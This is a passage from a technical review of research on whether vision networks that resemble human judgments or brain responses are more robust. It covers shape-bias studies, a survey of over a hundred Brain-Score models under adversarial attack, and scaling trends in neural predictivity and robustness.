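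On standard classification of natural photographs, however, the fine-tuned networks mostly did worse than the originals. The researchers suggest that judgments based on appearance may not help when similar-looking pictures belong to different categories, such as two species of bird. Performance on the clothing test rose quickly early in fine-tuning, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above its starting point.

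To test whether any triplets would help, the researchers fine-tuned networks on equally large samples from three other sources. THINGS judgments made counting and clothing retrieval worse. Judgments about small distortions, such as blur and color changes, had little effect, as did triplets built from ImageNet labels without human similarity judgments. The gains from NIGHTS therefore did not come simply from additional training or category information.

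The gains may still have come partly from the NIGHTS images rather than the human judgments. NIGHTS contains many triplets whose images differ in pose or number of objects, and training on them could improve counting regardless of who supplied the answers. One of the networks had already learned from generated images and still improved, so exposure to generated images is unlikely to explain the gains. A stricter control would keep the NIGHTS triplets but replace the human answers with those of another vision network, as UnAligNet does for ImageNet.

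## Comparing over a hundred models: overall likeness and shape bias

The experiments described so far changed a few networks at a time. Hoak and colleagues compared well over a hundred existing networks to see whether the more human-like or brain-like ones resist adversarial attacks better. Average likeness predicted robustness poorly. Some of the individual tests that predicted it best concerned texture and shape, which fits an older claim that networks become more robust when they rely on shape as people do. Later experiments raised shape bias in other ways and mostly did not find the expected robustness.

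### Average likeness and robust accuracy

Brain-Score had scores for 434 models, of which 240 were available to run. Hoak and colleagues kept 144 of these, each with scores on 105 benchmarks. They removed models that did not suit ImageNet or would not run in the attack software, including all seven VOneNets. An earlier version of the study used 118 models and 106 benchmarks.

The researchers attacked every model with AutoAttack at three attack sizes and sorted the benchmarks into three groups: neural, behavioral and engineering. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on clean, corrupted or otherwise altered pictures. For each group, they averaged each model's scores and fitted a straight line to predict robust accuracy from that average. The table gives the share of the variance in robust accuracy that each line explains.

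| Average score | Attack of 0.25/255 | Attack of 0.5/255 | Attack of 1/255 | Highest share in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13% |
| Behavioral | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% | 27% |

A share of 9.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. None of the three relationships in the later version is statistically significant at a size of 1/255, although Hoak and colleagues found a significant relationship for neural scores at that size in the first version.

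Engineering scores, which do not measure likeness, were the best predictors of robustness to the smallest attack. General accuracy probably explains much of this, because a network cannot classify more images correctly under attack than without one, and a very weak attack preserves much of its original accuracy. Accuracy may also explain part of the small correlation between neural scores and robustness, since more accurate networks can score higher on likeness too. The fitted lines use one predictor at a time, so they do not separate the effects of accuracy and likeness.

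### Small attacks and related models

The largest attack in the survey was 1/255, a quarter of the 4/255 that researchers usually use on ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues chose small attacks because larger ones would have reduced most models' accuracy to nearly zero, leaving no differences to compare. Even 1/255 comes close to doing this, since it left an ordinary ResNet50 with almost no accuracy in tests by Piper and colleagues. So the comparison at the largest size is probably mostly between a minority of models with adversarial training and all the rest.

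In their survey, Hoak and colleagues drew a map that places models with similar benchmark scores near each other. The robust models formed a tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones were scattered. They take this as evidence that a particular kind of alignment leads to robustness. But if the robust models are mainly adversarially trained versions of a few designs, that alone would make them cluster. The collection contains many variants of the same architectures, such as ResNet and VGG, and the significance tests treat each variant as an independent observation.

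The researchers also correlated robust accuracy with each benchmark separately. For many behavioral benchmarks, these correlations were negative at 0.5/255 and 1/255, so models that behaved more like people on these tests tended to be less robust. Adversarial training could produce this pattern, because it makes networks robust while lowering their accuracy on clean images and on low-contrast ones, where people do well.

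In the later version, the benchmarks with the most negative correlations in the neural group were typically those that used fMRI. Yet Shao and colleagues had made networks more robust by training them on fMRI data. Both results can be true because existing models differ in many ways besides how well they match brain scans. A correlation across models can therefore be a misleading guide to what would happen if someone changed one of them.

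With 105 benchmarks and three attack sizes, there are 315 correlations to choose from. If likeness and robustness were unrelated, about 16 would pass the usual significance test by chance. The pattern also changed between the two versions. In the first, correlations for neural benchmarks stayed positive and fairly stable as attacks grew, while those for engineering benchmarks ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. In the later version, which had more models and used rank correlations, the engineering benchmarks were the stable group and the neural ones varied widely.

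### What the texture and shape benchmarks measure

Hoak and colleagues call some individual benchmarks strong predictors of robustness. The color scale on their correlation chart runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so "moderate" may be a better word. The benchmarks that remained the best predictors at 1/255 were of two kinds.

One kind is a neural benchmark that measures how well a network's activations predict the responses of monkey neurons to pictures of natural textures, such as bark or gravel. In the first version, robust models scored higher on this test for both V1 and V2. In the later version, the V2 test had the strongest positive correlation with robustness of any neural benchmark at 1/255. A high score means that the network's responses to textures resemble those of the neurons, which does not imply that the network prefers to classify objects by their texture.

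The other kind of benchmark measures shape bias with cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture come from different objects. A model scores higher if it names the object that supplied the shape. The first version of the survey describes all these benchmarks as measures of a model's selectivity for texture. That description is easy to misread, because robust models represented texture more as monkey neurons do but chose shape more often when the two disagreed.

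Hoak and colleagues conclude that raising scores on these benchmarks is a promising way to make models more robust. Their survey can't test this because they did not change any model. Other researchers had already done the experiments for shape bias.

### Training on stylized pictures

The idea that shape bias brings robustness comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the type of image classifier that includes ResNet.) They made 1,280 cue-conflict images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and networks then sorted these images into 16 categories. If a person or network classified *s* images by shape and *t* images by texture, then

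$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{s}{s+t}$$

Answers that match neither cue do not count. The formula is still in use, for instance in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four networks trained on ImageNet scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned the easiest solution. A network that used only patches 9 pixels wide, too small to show the outline of an object, still included the right answer in its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures.

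To make this shortcut useless, they created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A stylized cat keeps its outline, but its fur may now look like thick brushstrokes, so texture no longer reveals the category. The network with 9-pixel vision scored only 10% on this dataset. A normal ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached a shape bias of 81%.

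That network was also more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. It did better on almost every kind of distortion the researchers tried, except blur, although it had seen none of them in training. But its accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was lower, at 60.2% compared with 76.1%. Training on both stylized and ordinary pictures raised this to 74.6% and improved results on 13 of 15 common corruptions, reducing the overall corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3.

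Geirhos and colleagues argued that the gain came from greater use of shape, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb local textures but leave an object's outline fairly intact. Their paper's subtitle is a causal claim, that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". But stylizing the training pictures made texture useless and also exposed the network to a huge variety of colors, contrasts and surface patterns. Such variety often improves robustness, whether or not it changes how much the network uses shape.

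### Raising shape bias without changing style

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of learning shape from the effect of seeing varied styles. They used an edge-detection program to turn the training pictures into line drawings. A line drawing contains an object's contours and almost no texture, so a network trained on these drawings has to learn shape without seeing varied styles.

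The researchers trained copies of ResNet18 on 20 ImageNet categories. Except for the ordinary network, each copy trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on altered and ordinary pictures together. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean pictures, so their results on corrupted ones are easy to compare. To measure the use of shape, the researchers counted each network's shape and texture choices on 100 cue-conflict images. The table adds the shape bias calculated from these counts.

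| Training pictures | Shape choices | Texture choices | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Line drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized line drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Line drawings, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized line drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

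Training on line drawings quadrupled the number of shape choices but left the network slightly less robust than the ordinary one. Adding line drawings to stylized photographs nearly doubled the shape choices but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by 6 points. The most robust network, which learned from a blend that kept the photographs' own textures, had the lowest shape bias of all the networks trained on altered pictures.

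Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles improve robustness and that shape bias is mostly a byproduct. They found a similar pattern with 200 categories and other network designs. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Line drawings might discard so much information that they harm a network and hide a benefit from shape. The blend provides some evidence against this, because the network that did best also relied less on shape.

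A further experiment suggests that networks trained on ordinary photographs already learn features that survive blur and features that capture shape, but give them little weight. The researchers took one such network and froze everything except the few parameters that rescale and shift its activations. Adjusting only those parameters on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on stylized pictures instead raised the number of shape choices from 63 to 130 out of 400.

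### Forty-eight versions of one network

Mummadi and colleagues tested only common corruptions. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, used a wider range of tests, including adversarial attacks. They also avoided a weakness of the Hoak survey by comparing 48 networks with the same design, ResNet-50, and the same ImageNet training pictures. The networks differed only in how researchers had trained them, for example with altered pictures, adversarial training or a modern training recipe.

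Across all 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias tended to have lower accuracy on ordinary test pictures. On the other tests, the relationship between shape bias and accuracy depended on whether the networks had adversarial training. Among networks without it, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other renditions, but not with accuracy on any other test. This correlation is plausible because a sketch of a dog has a dog's outline but not its fur.

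Among networks with adversarial training, shape bias rose steadily as the attacks used in training grew larger, while accuracy on each kind of test first rose and then fell. Robustness to attacks peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5, far below the human level. All the most attack-resistant networks had adversarial training, so Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the apparent link between balanced shape bias and robustness may be spurious.

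The same warning applies to the survey by Hoak and colleagues. Adversarial training raises both robustness and shape bias, so the two will be correlated in a collection that includes some adversarially trained models, even if neither affects the other. A simple check would be to repeat the survey's analysis without those models.

Gavrikov and Keuper did not change shape bias directly, and their adversarially trained networks were very similar to each other, so they do not rule out that shape bias has some effect. They conclude that none of the biases they studied explains by itself how well a network generalizes.

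### The frequency band people use

Shape bias might instead result from something simpler, such as which spatial frequencies a network uses. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured this in 14 people and 76 networks. They added noise to low-contrast grayscale pictures, one frequency band at a time, and found how much noise in each band lowered accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band lowers accuracy a lot, the person or network must depend on that band.

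People depended on a narrow band of frequencies, roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, which is one octave (a doubling of frequency). The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore still harmed the networks. Networks with narrower bands had a higher shape bias. Band width alone accounted for 29% of the differences in shape bias, and width, position and overall sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%.

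Robustness showed the opposite pattern. In a series of ResNet-50s, stronger adversarial training made the networks more resistant to attack but also widened their bands, making them less like people's. Because the networks differed only in the strength of that training, this comparison is more informative than a correlation across unrelated models. If the measurement is right, a network can become more robust while becoming less human-like in this respect.

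However, adversarially trained networks' bands could look wider than they are, because these networks are poor at recognizing low-contrast pictures even without noise. Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this in their own networks, using many more test pictures. They report that adversarially trained networks then clustered among those with the narrowest bands, although one of their summary sentences implies the opposite. They also found no relationship between the position of the band and results on any of their tests.

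Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band to match people's might make it more robust. Shao and colleagues' spatial-frequency experiment, described earlier, gives little support to this idea. Training networks to rely on the human band made them less robust. So did training them to rely on both that band and very low frequencies, even though this brought their frequency preferences closer to those of the networks guided by brain scans.

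Shao and colleagues then did the reverse, scrambling only the human band in training pictures. Robustness fell, but by less than when they scrambled the very low frequencies. They also compared the networks with human brain scans. Most of the networks trained to prefer particular frequencies were no closer to V1, V4 or TO in representational similarity than an ordinary network, so copying this one human trait had not made most of them more brain-like overall.

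### Are ImageNet networks biased toward texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the starting point of this research in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointing to three problems with the original cue-conflict test. The "texture" in these images often includes recognizable pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair. It fills the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for texture than for shape. And people answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

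Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table shows their accuracy as a share of their accuracy on the original pictures.

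| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The standard ResNet50 lost far more accuracy when the researchers broke up local shapes than when they smoothed textures. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. CLIP came closest to people on these tests.

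The comparison is uneven because the shuffle was the stronger treatment. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that used both cues equally would probably still lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network.

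The disagreement is also partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues defined it broadly, including surfaces made of many small objects, such as rows of bottles, while Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's outline as local shape. Both groups found that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on small local details and that people cope much better without them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many cue-conflict images are hard to interpret. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People's preference for shape may therefore come partly from textures they could not recognize.

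The score also depends on which answers count. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could give any of their usual labels, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. When only the test's own categories counted, the figures for the same networks and images rose to 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

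Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias, being a ratio, doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise just because it gets worse at recognizing texture. In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments, training on stylized photographs gave a higher shape bias than training on line drawings (94% against 75%) but fewer shape choices (34 against 46). The ratio was higher because the network trained on stylized photographs had almost stopped responding to texture.

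As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately, using objects that people and networks can recognize from one cue alone. Each network gets one score for shape and another for texture, based on how high the correct label ranks among all its answers.

The problem with the ratio does not fully explain the correlation that Hoak and colleagues found. One of their cue-conflict benchmarks counts shape choices as a share of all answers, so a network cannot improve its score just by ignoring texture. Robust models tended to score higher on that benchmark too, which suggests that they do recognize more objects by shape.

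## Scaling: accuracy rises while the match to neurons stalls

For several years, networks that recognized objects more accurately also predicted neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better. In the original Brain-Score data, the correlation between the two was 0.92, though it was weaker among the best networks of the time. Once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, their match to IT neurons stalled or fell, while their accuracy on distorted and unfamiliar pictures kept rising. If the earlier trend had continued, larger networks would have become more brain-like without any brain data in their training, and would have gained whatever robustness comes with that.

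### A falling match to IT neurons

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, made the first strong case that neural predictivity no longer rose with accuracy. They took 104 models from the Brain-Score website and compared each one's ImageNet accuracy with how well it predicted three sets of IT recordings. On all three, neural predictivity fell as accuracy rose.

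One possible explanation was that the pictures shown during these recordings, which were grayscale and often computer-rendered, differed too much from ImageNet photographs. A simple classifier could tell the standard Brain-Score pictures from ImageNet pictures 98.7% of the time. The researchers therefore used recordings from two monkeys that viewed color photographs, which the classifier could barely tell from ImageNet pictures (56.5%, where guessing gives 50%).

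In these recordings, each monkey looked at a different point on a photograph each time it was shown, until every part had fallen where the neurons respond. This produced a map of which parts of the photograph excite each neuron. Linsley and colleagues divided the networks' activations into matching patches, fitted a linear model from these to the neurons' responses on all the photographs but one, and tested it on the one left out. Across 135 networks, they found the same trade-off as on Brain-Score. Self-supervised learning (training without labels), adversarial training and newer designs such as transformers did not remove it. In the maps, the most accurate networks often responded strongly to backgrounds, while the neurons responded to faces, objects and the context around faces, which may explain the trade-off.

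The new recordings are weak evidence for a general claim. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, so the many patches come from few independent pictures. The researchers recorded about 32 neurons at each of three sites, all in regions that respond strongly to faces, a category ImageNet lacks. No part of a picture appeared twice in the same position, so they could not measure a neuron's reliability and used a makeshift noise ceiling, the neuron's highest correlation with any other recorded neuron. The decline on Brain-Score's larger datasets is better evidence because those datasets don't have these problems.

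*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the analysis with hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library. About 30% of them recognized objects as accurately as people, and four did better. On Brain-Score, the match to IT rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best models explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that accuracy, the match declined. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data predicted the match to IT among the less accurate networks, but none of the factors the researchers tested, including size, design and training data, predicted it among the more accurate ones.

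### The neural harmonizer

The same laboratory had already developed the neural harmonizer, a training method that uses human judgments to change which parts of a picture a network relies on (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*). The judgments come from ClickMe, an online game in which a person marks the parts of a picture that matter for recognizing the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner network tries to name the object from them. The game produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

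For each of 84 networks, the researchers mapped how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's output (the gradient), then compared these maps with the human ones. DenseNet121 matched best, at 38% of the agreement between people. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network, at 85.8% on ImageNet, but its match was only 22%. Half of the networks matched the human maps no better than a single map made by averaging all the human maps, which mostly marks the middle of the picture.

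The harmonizer adds the mismatch between the two maps to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

*g* is the network's map and *φ* is the human map. *P*ᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so the network must match both the general region and the finer detail. The function *z* rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. The last term is weight decay on the network's weights *θ*.

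Linsley and colleagues found that six harmonized networks predicted the IT neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network at all three recording sites. They concluded that harmonization breaks the trade-off between accuracy and neural predictivity. But the six networks were 69% to 79% accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works at the higher accuracies where the decline in neural predictivity is clearest.

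The gain may also depend on the choice of neurons, because people playing ClickMe tend to mark the faces of animals and the neurons came from face-selective regions. Training on any maps that emphasize faces, or that separate objects from backgrounds, might have helped as much. Researchers could test this by training networks on automatically drawn object outlines, or on the averaged human map, and comparing how well these networks and harmonized ones match ordinary IT recordings.

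### Harmonized networks under attack

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether harmonized networks are more robust. They used PGD attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to find the smallest change that altered a network's answer. The average ℓ2 size of that change was 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. The harmonized network was more accurate on clean pictures, by 14% according to the researchers.

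The researchers also found that successful attacks on harmonized networks concentrated on the features people use, for example by distorting a monkey's face and leaving the background alone. They argue that such attacks are less dangerous because they would also disturb a person looking at the picture. But they inferred this from the ClickMe maps and did not show the attacked pictures to people.

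The sizes are probably too high, because each attack took only three steps and a longer search might find smaller changes that work. Gradient masking is a particular concern because the harmonizer trains a network's gradients to look like human maps, which could make them less useful to PGD. A small additional test with a slower attack gave a similar pattern, but that attack also follows gradients. AutoAttack would be a better test because it includes a search without gradients.

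### Six hundred networks trained under controlled conditions

Public networks differ in many ways, so a trend across them does not isolate the effect of scale. Gokce and Schrimpf instead trained more than 600 networks themselves. They used standard designs, including ResNets and Vision Transformers, and varied the width and depth of some. The training sets ranged from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a dataset of everyday object categories.

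They then related each network's likeness scores to its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. With *C* in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves are

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

$$S_{\text{behavioral}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

A score of 1 is the best the data allow. The neural score covers V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the behavioral score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as people or monkeys do. At *C* = 10⁶, *C*^−0.16 is 0.110, so the neural score is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.110 = 0.42. *C*^−0.06 is 0.437, so the behavioral score is 1 − 1.4 × 0.437 = 0.39.

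| *C* | Operations in training | Neural predictivity | Behavioral alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10⁸ | 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.03 to the neural score and 0.15 to the behavioral one. The neural curve never passes 0.48, less than half of the best possible score. The behavioral curve approaches 1, but each hundredfold increase removes only about a quarter of the remaining gap. A score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, more than ten trillion times as many as in the first row. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

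Adding data helped more than enlarging the network. Overall likeness for a given amount of compute, *C*, is estimated to be highest when training data grows as *C*^0.7 and network size as *C*^0.3. With a hundred times the compute, that means about 25 times as much data and a network four times as large. Networks trained on photographs of places scored below the trend for ordinary object datasets, and training on handwritten digits barely improved likeness.

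Scale improved the match to behavior most, followed by the match to IT, V4, V2 and V1. Before any training, some networks already matched neurons to a degree because of their design alone, while every network had a behavioral score near zero. The neural score therefore starts higher, which leaves less room for training to improve it.

The plateau does not seem to depend on how the networks were trained. Gokce and Schrimpf found it again in ResNets trained without labels and in 94 existing networks, some trained on very large collections of web images. Brief adversarial training moved networks further along the same curves. Language models' ability to predict brain activity also appears to level off early. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with about 3 billion parameters predict it as well as those with 7 to 14 billion.

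### Why one study finds a decline and the other a plateau

Part of the difference comes from the curve that Gokce and Schrimpf chose to fit. Their formula subtracts a shrinking amount from a fixed limit, so the curve can only rise and level off. It would show a plateau even if neural predictivity fell slightly among the largest networks.

Linsley and colleagues focused instead on the highest neural score that any network reaches at each level of accuracy. A few unusual models can determine this upper edge. On Brain-Score, the peak is a single recurrent network, and it would be somewhere else without that network. Some of the examples given for a decline also fit a plateau. For example, one ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the new IT recordings just as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%.

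The networks differ too. In a public collection, the most accurate models tend to be newer, with different designs, more training data and more elaborate training methods. Any of these could lower the match to neurons even if size does not. Gokce and Schrimpf kept much more the same across their networks, but many of those networks learned from only a few pictures per category. These probably scored well below 70% accuracy, a range in which both groups find that accuracy and the match to neurons rise together.

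In both studies, further gains in accuracy no longer improve the match to these recordings. The benchmarks may partly explain this limit. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that, with human brain scans and a fitted linear map, the best vision models already match one person's brain as well as another person's brain does.

### Size, training and pictures varied separately

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models still matched the brain more closely. DINOv3 is a family of Vision Transformers that learn from unlabelled pictures. The researchers trained eight versions from scratch, which let them vary network size, training length and picture type one at a time. They compared the networks with fMRI scans of eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four people. MEG records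 the magnetic fields of brain activity.

For four versions trained on the same 1.7 billion pictures, the average correlation between predicted and measured fMRI responses was as follows.

| Version | Parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The correlations are low because they average over many parts of the brain, including areas that respond only weakly to pictures. All the differences are statistically significant, so the study shows no sign of a decline over this range. But each step roughly quadruples the number of parameters for tiny, shrinking gains of 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002, a pattern consistent with an approaching plateau. A separate analysis of a version with 7 billion parameters ended at about 0.09, lower than the Small version in the table, although the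 two analyses may not be directly comparable.

Size helped mainly in higher areas, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex that Brain-Score's monkey recordings do not cover. In V1 and V2, it mattered only among the smallest networks. This fits the order that Gokce and Schrimpf found, and it may explain why Raugel and colleagues still saw some improvement. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter version's correlation from 0.03 to 0.09, and it reached half its final value after about 2% of training. The early visual areas reached half their final scores first and the prefrontal areas last.

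To test the effect of picture type, the researchers trained three Large versions on 10 million pictures each, one on everyday photographs and street views, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, but the one trained on everyday pictures matched the brain best in every area studied. The people in the scanner had also viewed everyday photographs, so this network had the advantage of being tested on the kind of picture it was trained on.

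*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models with brain recordings and also found a moderate positive correlation between ImageNet accuracy and brain alignment. But the correlation covers the whole range of accuracy, so the weaker models could account for much of it. The evidence for a decline in alignment therefore comes mostly from monkey IT, while the evidence for small or vanishing gains is broader.

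### Distribution shift: more robust, and less like people

Neither Linsley and colleagues nor Gokce and Schrimpf measured robustness in their scaling studies, but other researchers have. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They altered test pictures in six ways, including color changes, overlaid geometric patterns, common corruptions and artistic renditions. A model's failure rate is the share of the pictures it originally classified correctly that it gets wrong after the change.

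On average, the failure rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in model size, and 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tend to have more training data, so the researchers fitted the two together:

$$\text{failure rate} = 137.67 - 12.53\,\log_{10} N - 0.46\,\log_{10} D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. Almost all of the improvement then goes with size. This is the reverse of the pattern for likeness, where data helped more than size. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 36 models differ in much more than scale. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected pictures, far fewer than some of its rivals. Despite the paper's title, none of these changes is an optimized attack. The researchers did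 not use the models' gradients, and they set no limit on the size of a change.

Some of the improvement on older tests may come from familiarity. Large collections of web images contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so the standard corruptions are no longer new to a network trained on these collections. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and compared them with 19 people in a laboratory.

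The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the test. They were far ahead on stickers, overlapping geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. People and models were close on the other three distortions, though people beat every model at the highest strength of the one that broke the picture into vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had done much better than networks on distorted pictures.

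The models had not become more human-like. Error consistency, which measures whether a model and a person fail on the same pictures, ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li, Klein and colleagues think that the models use cues people don't, probably including background pixels. Gokce and Schrimpf did find a steady rise in behavioral alignment, but they used undistorted pictures and measured which objects a network confuses. A network can learn that dogs look more like bears than like cars and still fail on different distorted pictures than a person does.

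### Attacks remain effective

Scale has brought less protection against adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Alignment* tested 283 networks and found that the size of the change needed to fool a network rose with its ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.70. One very large network needed changes about as large as those for adversarially trained ResNets. Some large networks take larger images, which raises the ℓ2 size of a change even if each pixel changes by the same amount. The ℓ∞ measure avoids this problem, and it gave a correlation of 0.72. But attacks on more accurate networks overlapped less with the features people use, with a correlation of −0.53.

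These attacks again use three steps, and a larger average change can still be too small for a person to notice. DINOv2, the most robust model in Zimmerli and colleagues' survey, handles common image damage far better than deliberate attacks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that the smallest version of DINOv2 coped well with blur, compression and loss of color, but an ordinary PGD attack ruined its performance. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports a similar collapse in classification and outlining objects when an attacker has access to the network's internals.

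Scale improves robustness more when networks are adversarially trained. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes how to divide compute between network size and data for such networks, much as Gokce and Schrimpf did for likeness to the brain. But *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes in its summary of vision research that scale alone is not a full solution.

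### Robustness without a better match to neurons

If networks became more robust to distribution shift while their neural predictivity stayed level, then higher neural predictivity is not necessary for that kind of robustness. Neural predictivity would also be a poor guide to how much more robust a large network is than a smaller one. Engineers achieved the improvement with larger networks, more data and better training.

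Brain data could still help, since Shao and colleagues made networks of a fixed size more robust by training them to match late visual areas. Scale may be another way to make networks more robust. The trends also come from different sets of networks. Linsley's group measured neural predictivity in 135 networks and resistance to attack in 283, all from the TIMM library. Comparing the networks that appear in both sets would show whether those with lower neural predictivity are also harder to attack.

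General accuracy complicates such a comparison because it affects both scores. In a conference abstract, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) accounted for it by using effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on unusual pictures minus the accuracy expected from its results on ordinary ones. Suppose networks with 76% accuracy on ordinary photographs usually get 40% on sketches. One of these networks that gets 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points, and one that gets 38% has −2.

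The researchers compared the effective robustness of 70 ImageNet networks with how well their representations matched human fMRI scans. Networks that were more robust to changes in texture consistently matched the early visual areas V1 and V2 better, whether the people scanned had seen natural or synthetic pictures. In the higher areas V4 and IT, robustness was related to the match only when they had seen synthetic pictures.

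So a likeness score based on ordinary photographs may miss what distinguishes robust networks in the higher areas. People and networks can respond alike to a clear photograph of a dog for different reasons, and an unusual picture is more likely to reveal the difference. The abstract doesn't give the strength of the correlations, and related networks could account for some of them. Still, repeating the scaling studies with recordings of responses to unusual pictures would be a practical way to check the plateau.

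## Whether a high likeness score shows a real match

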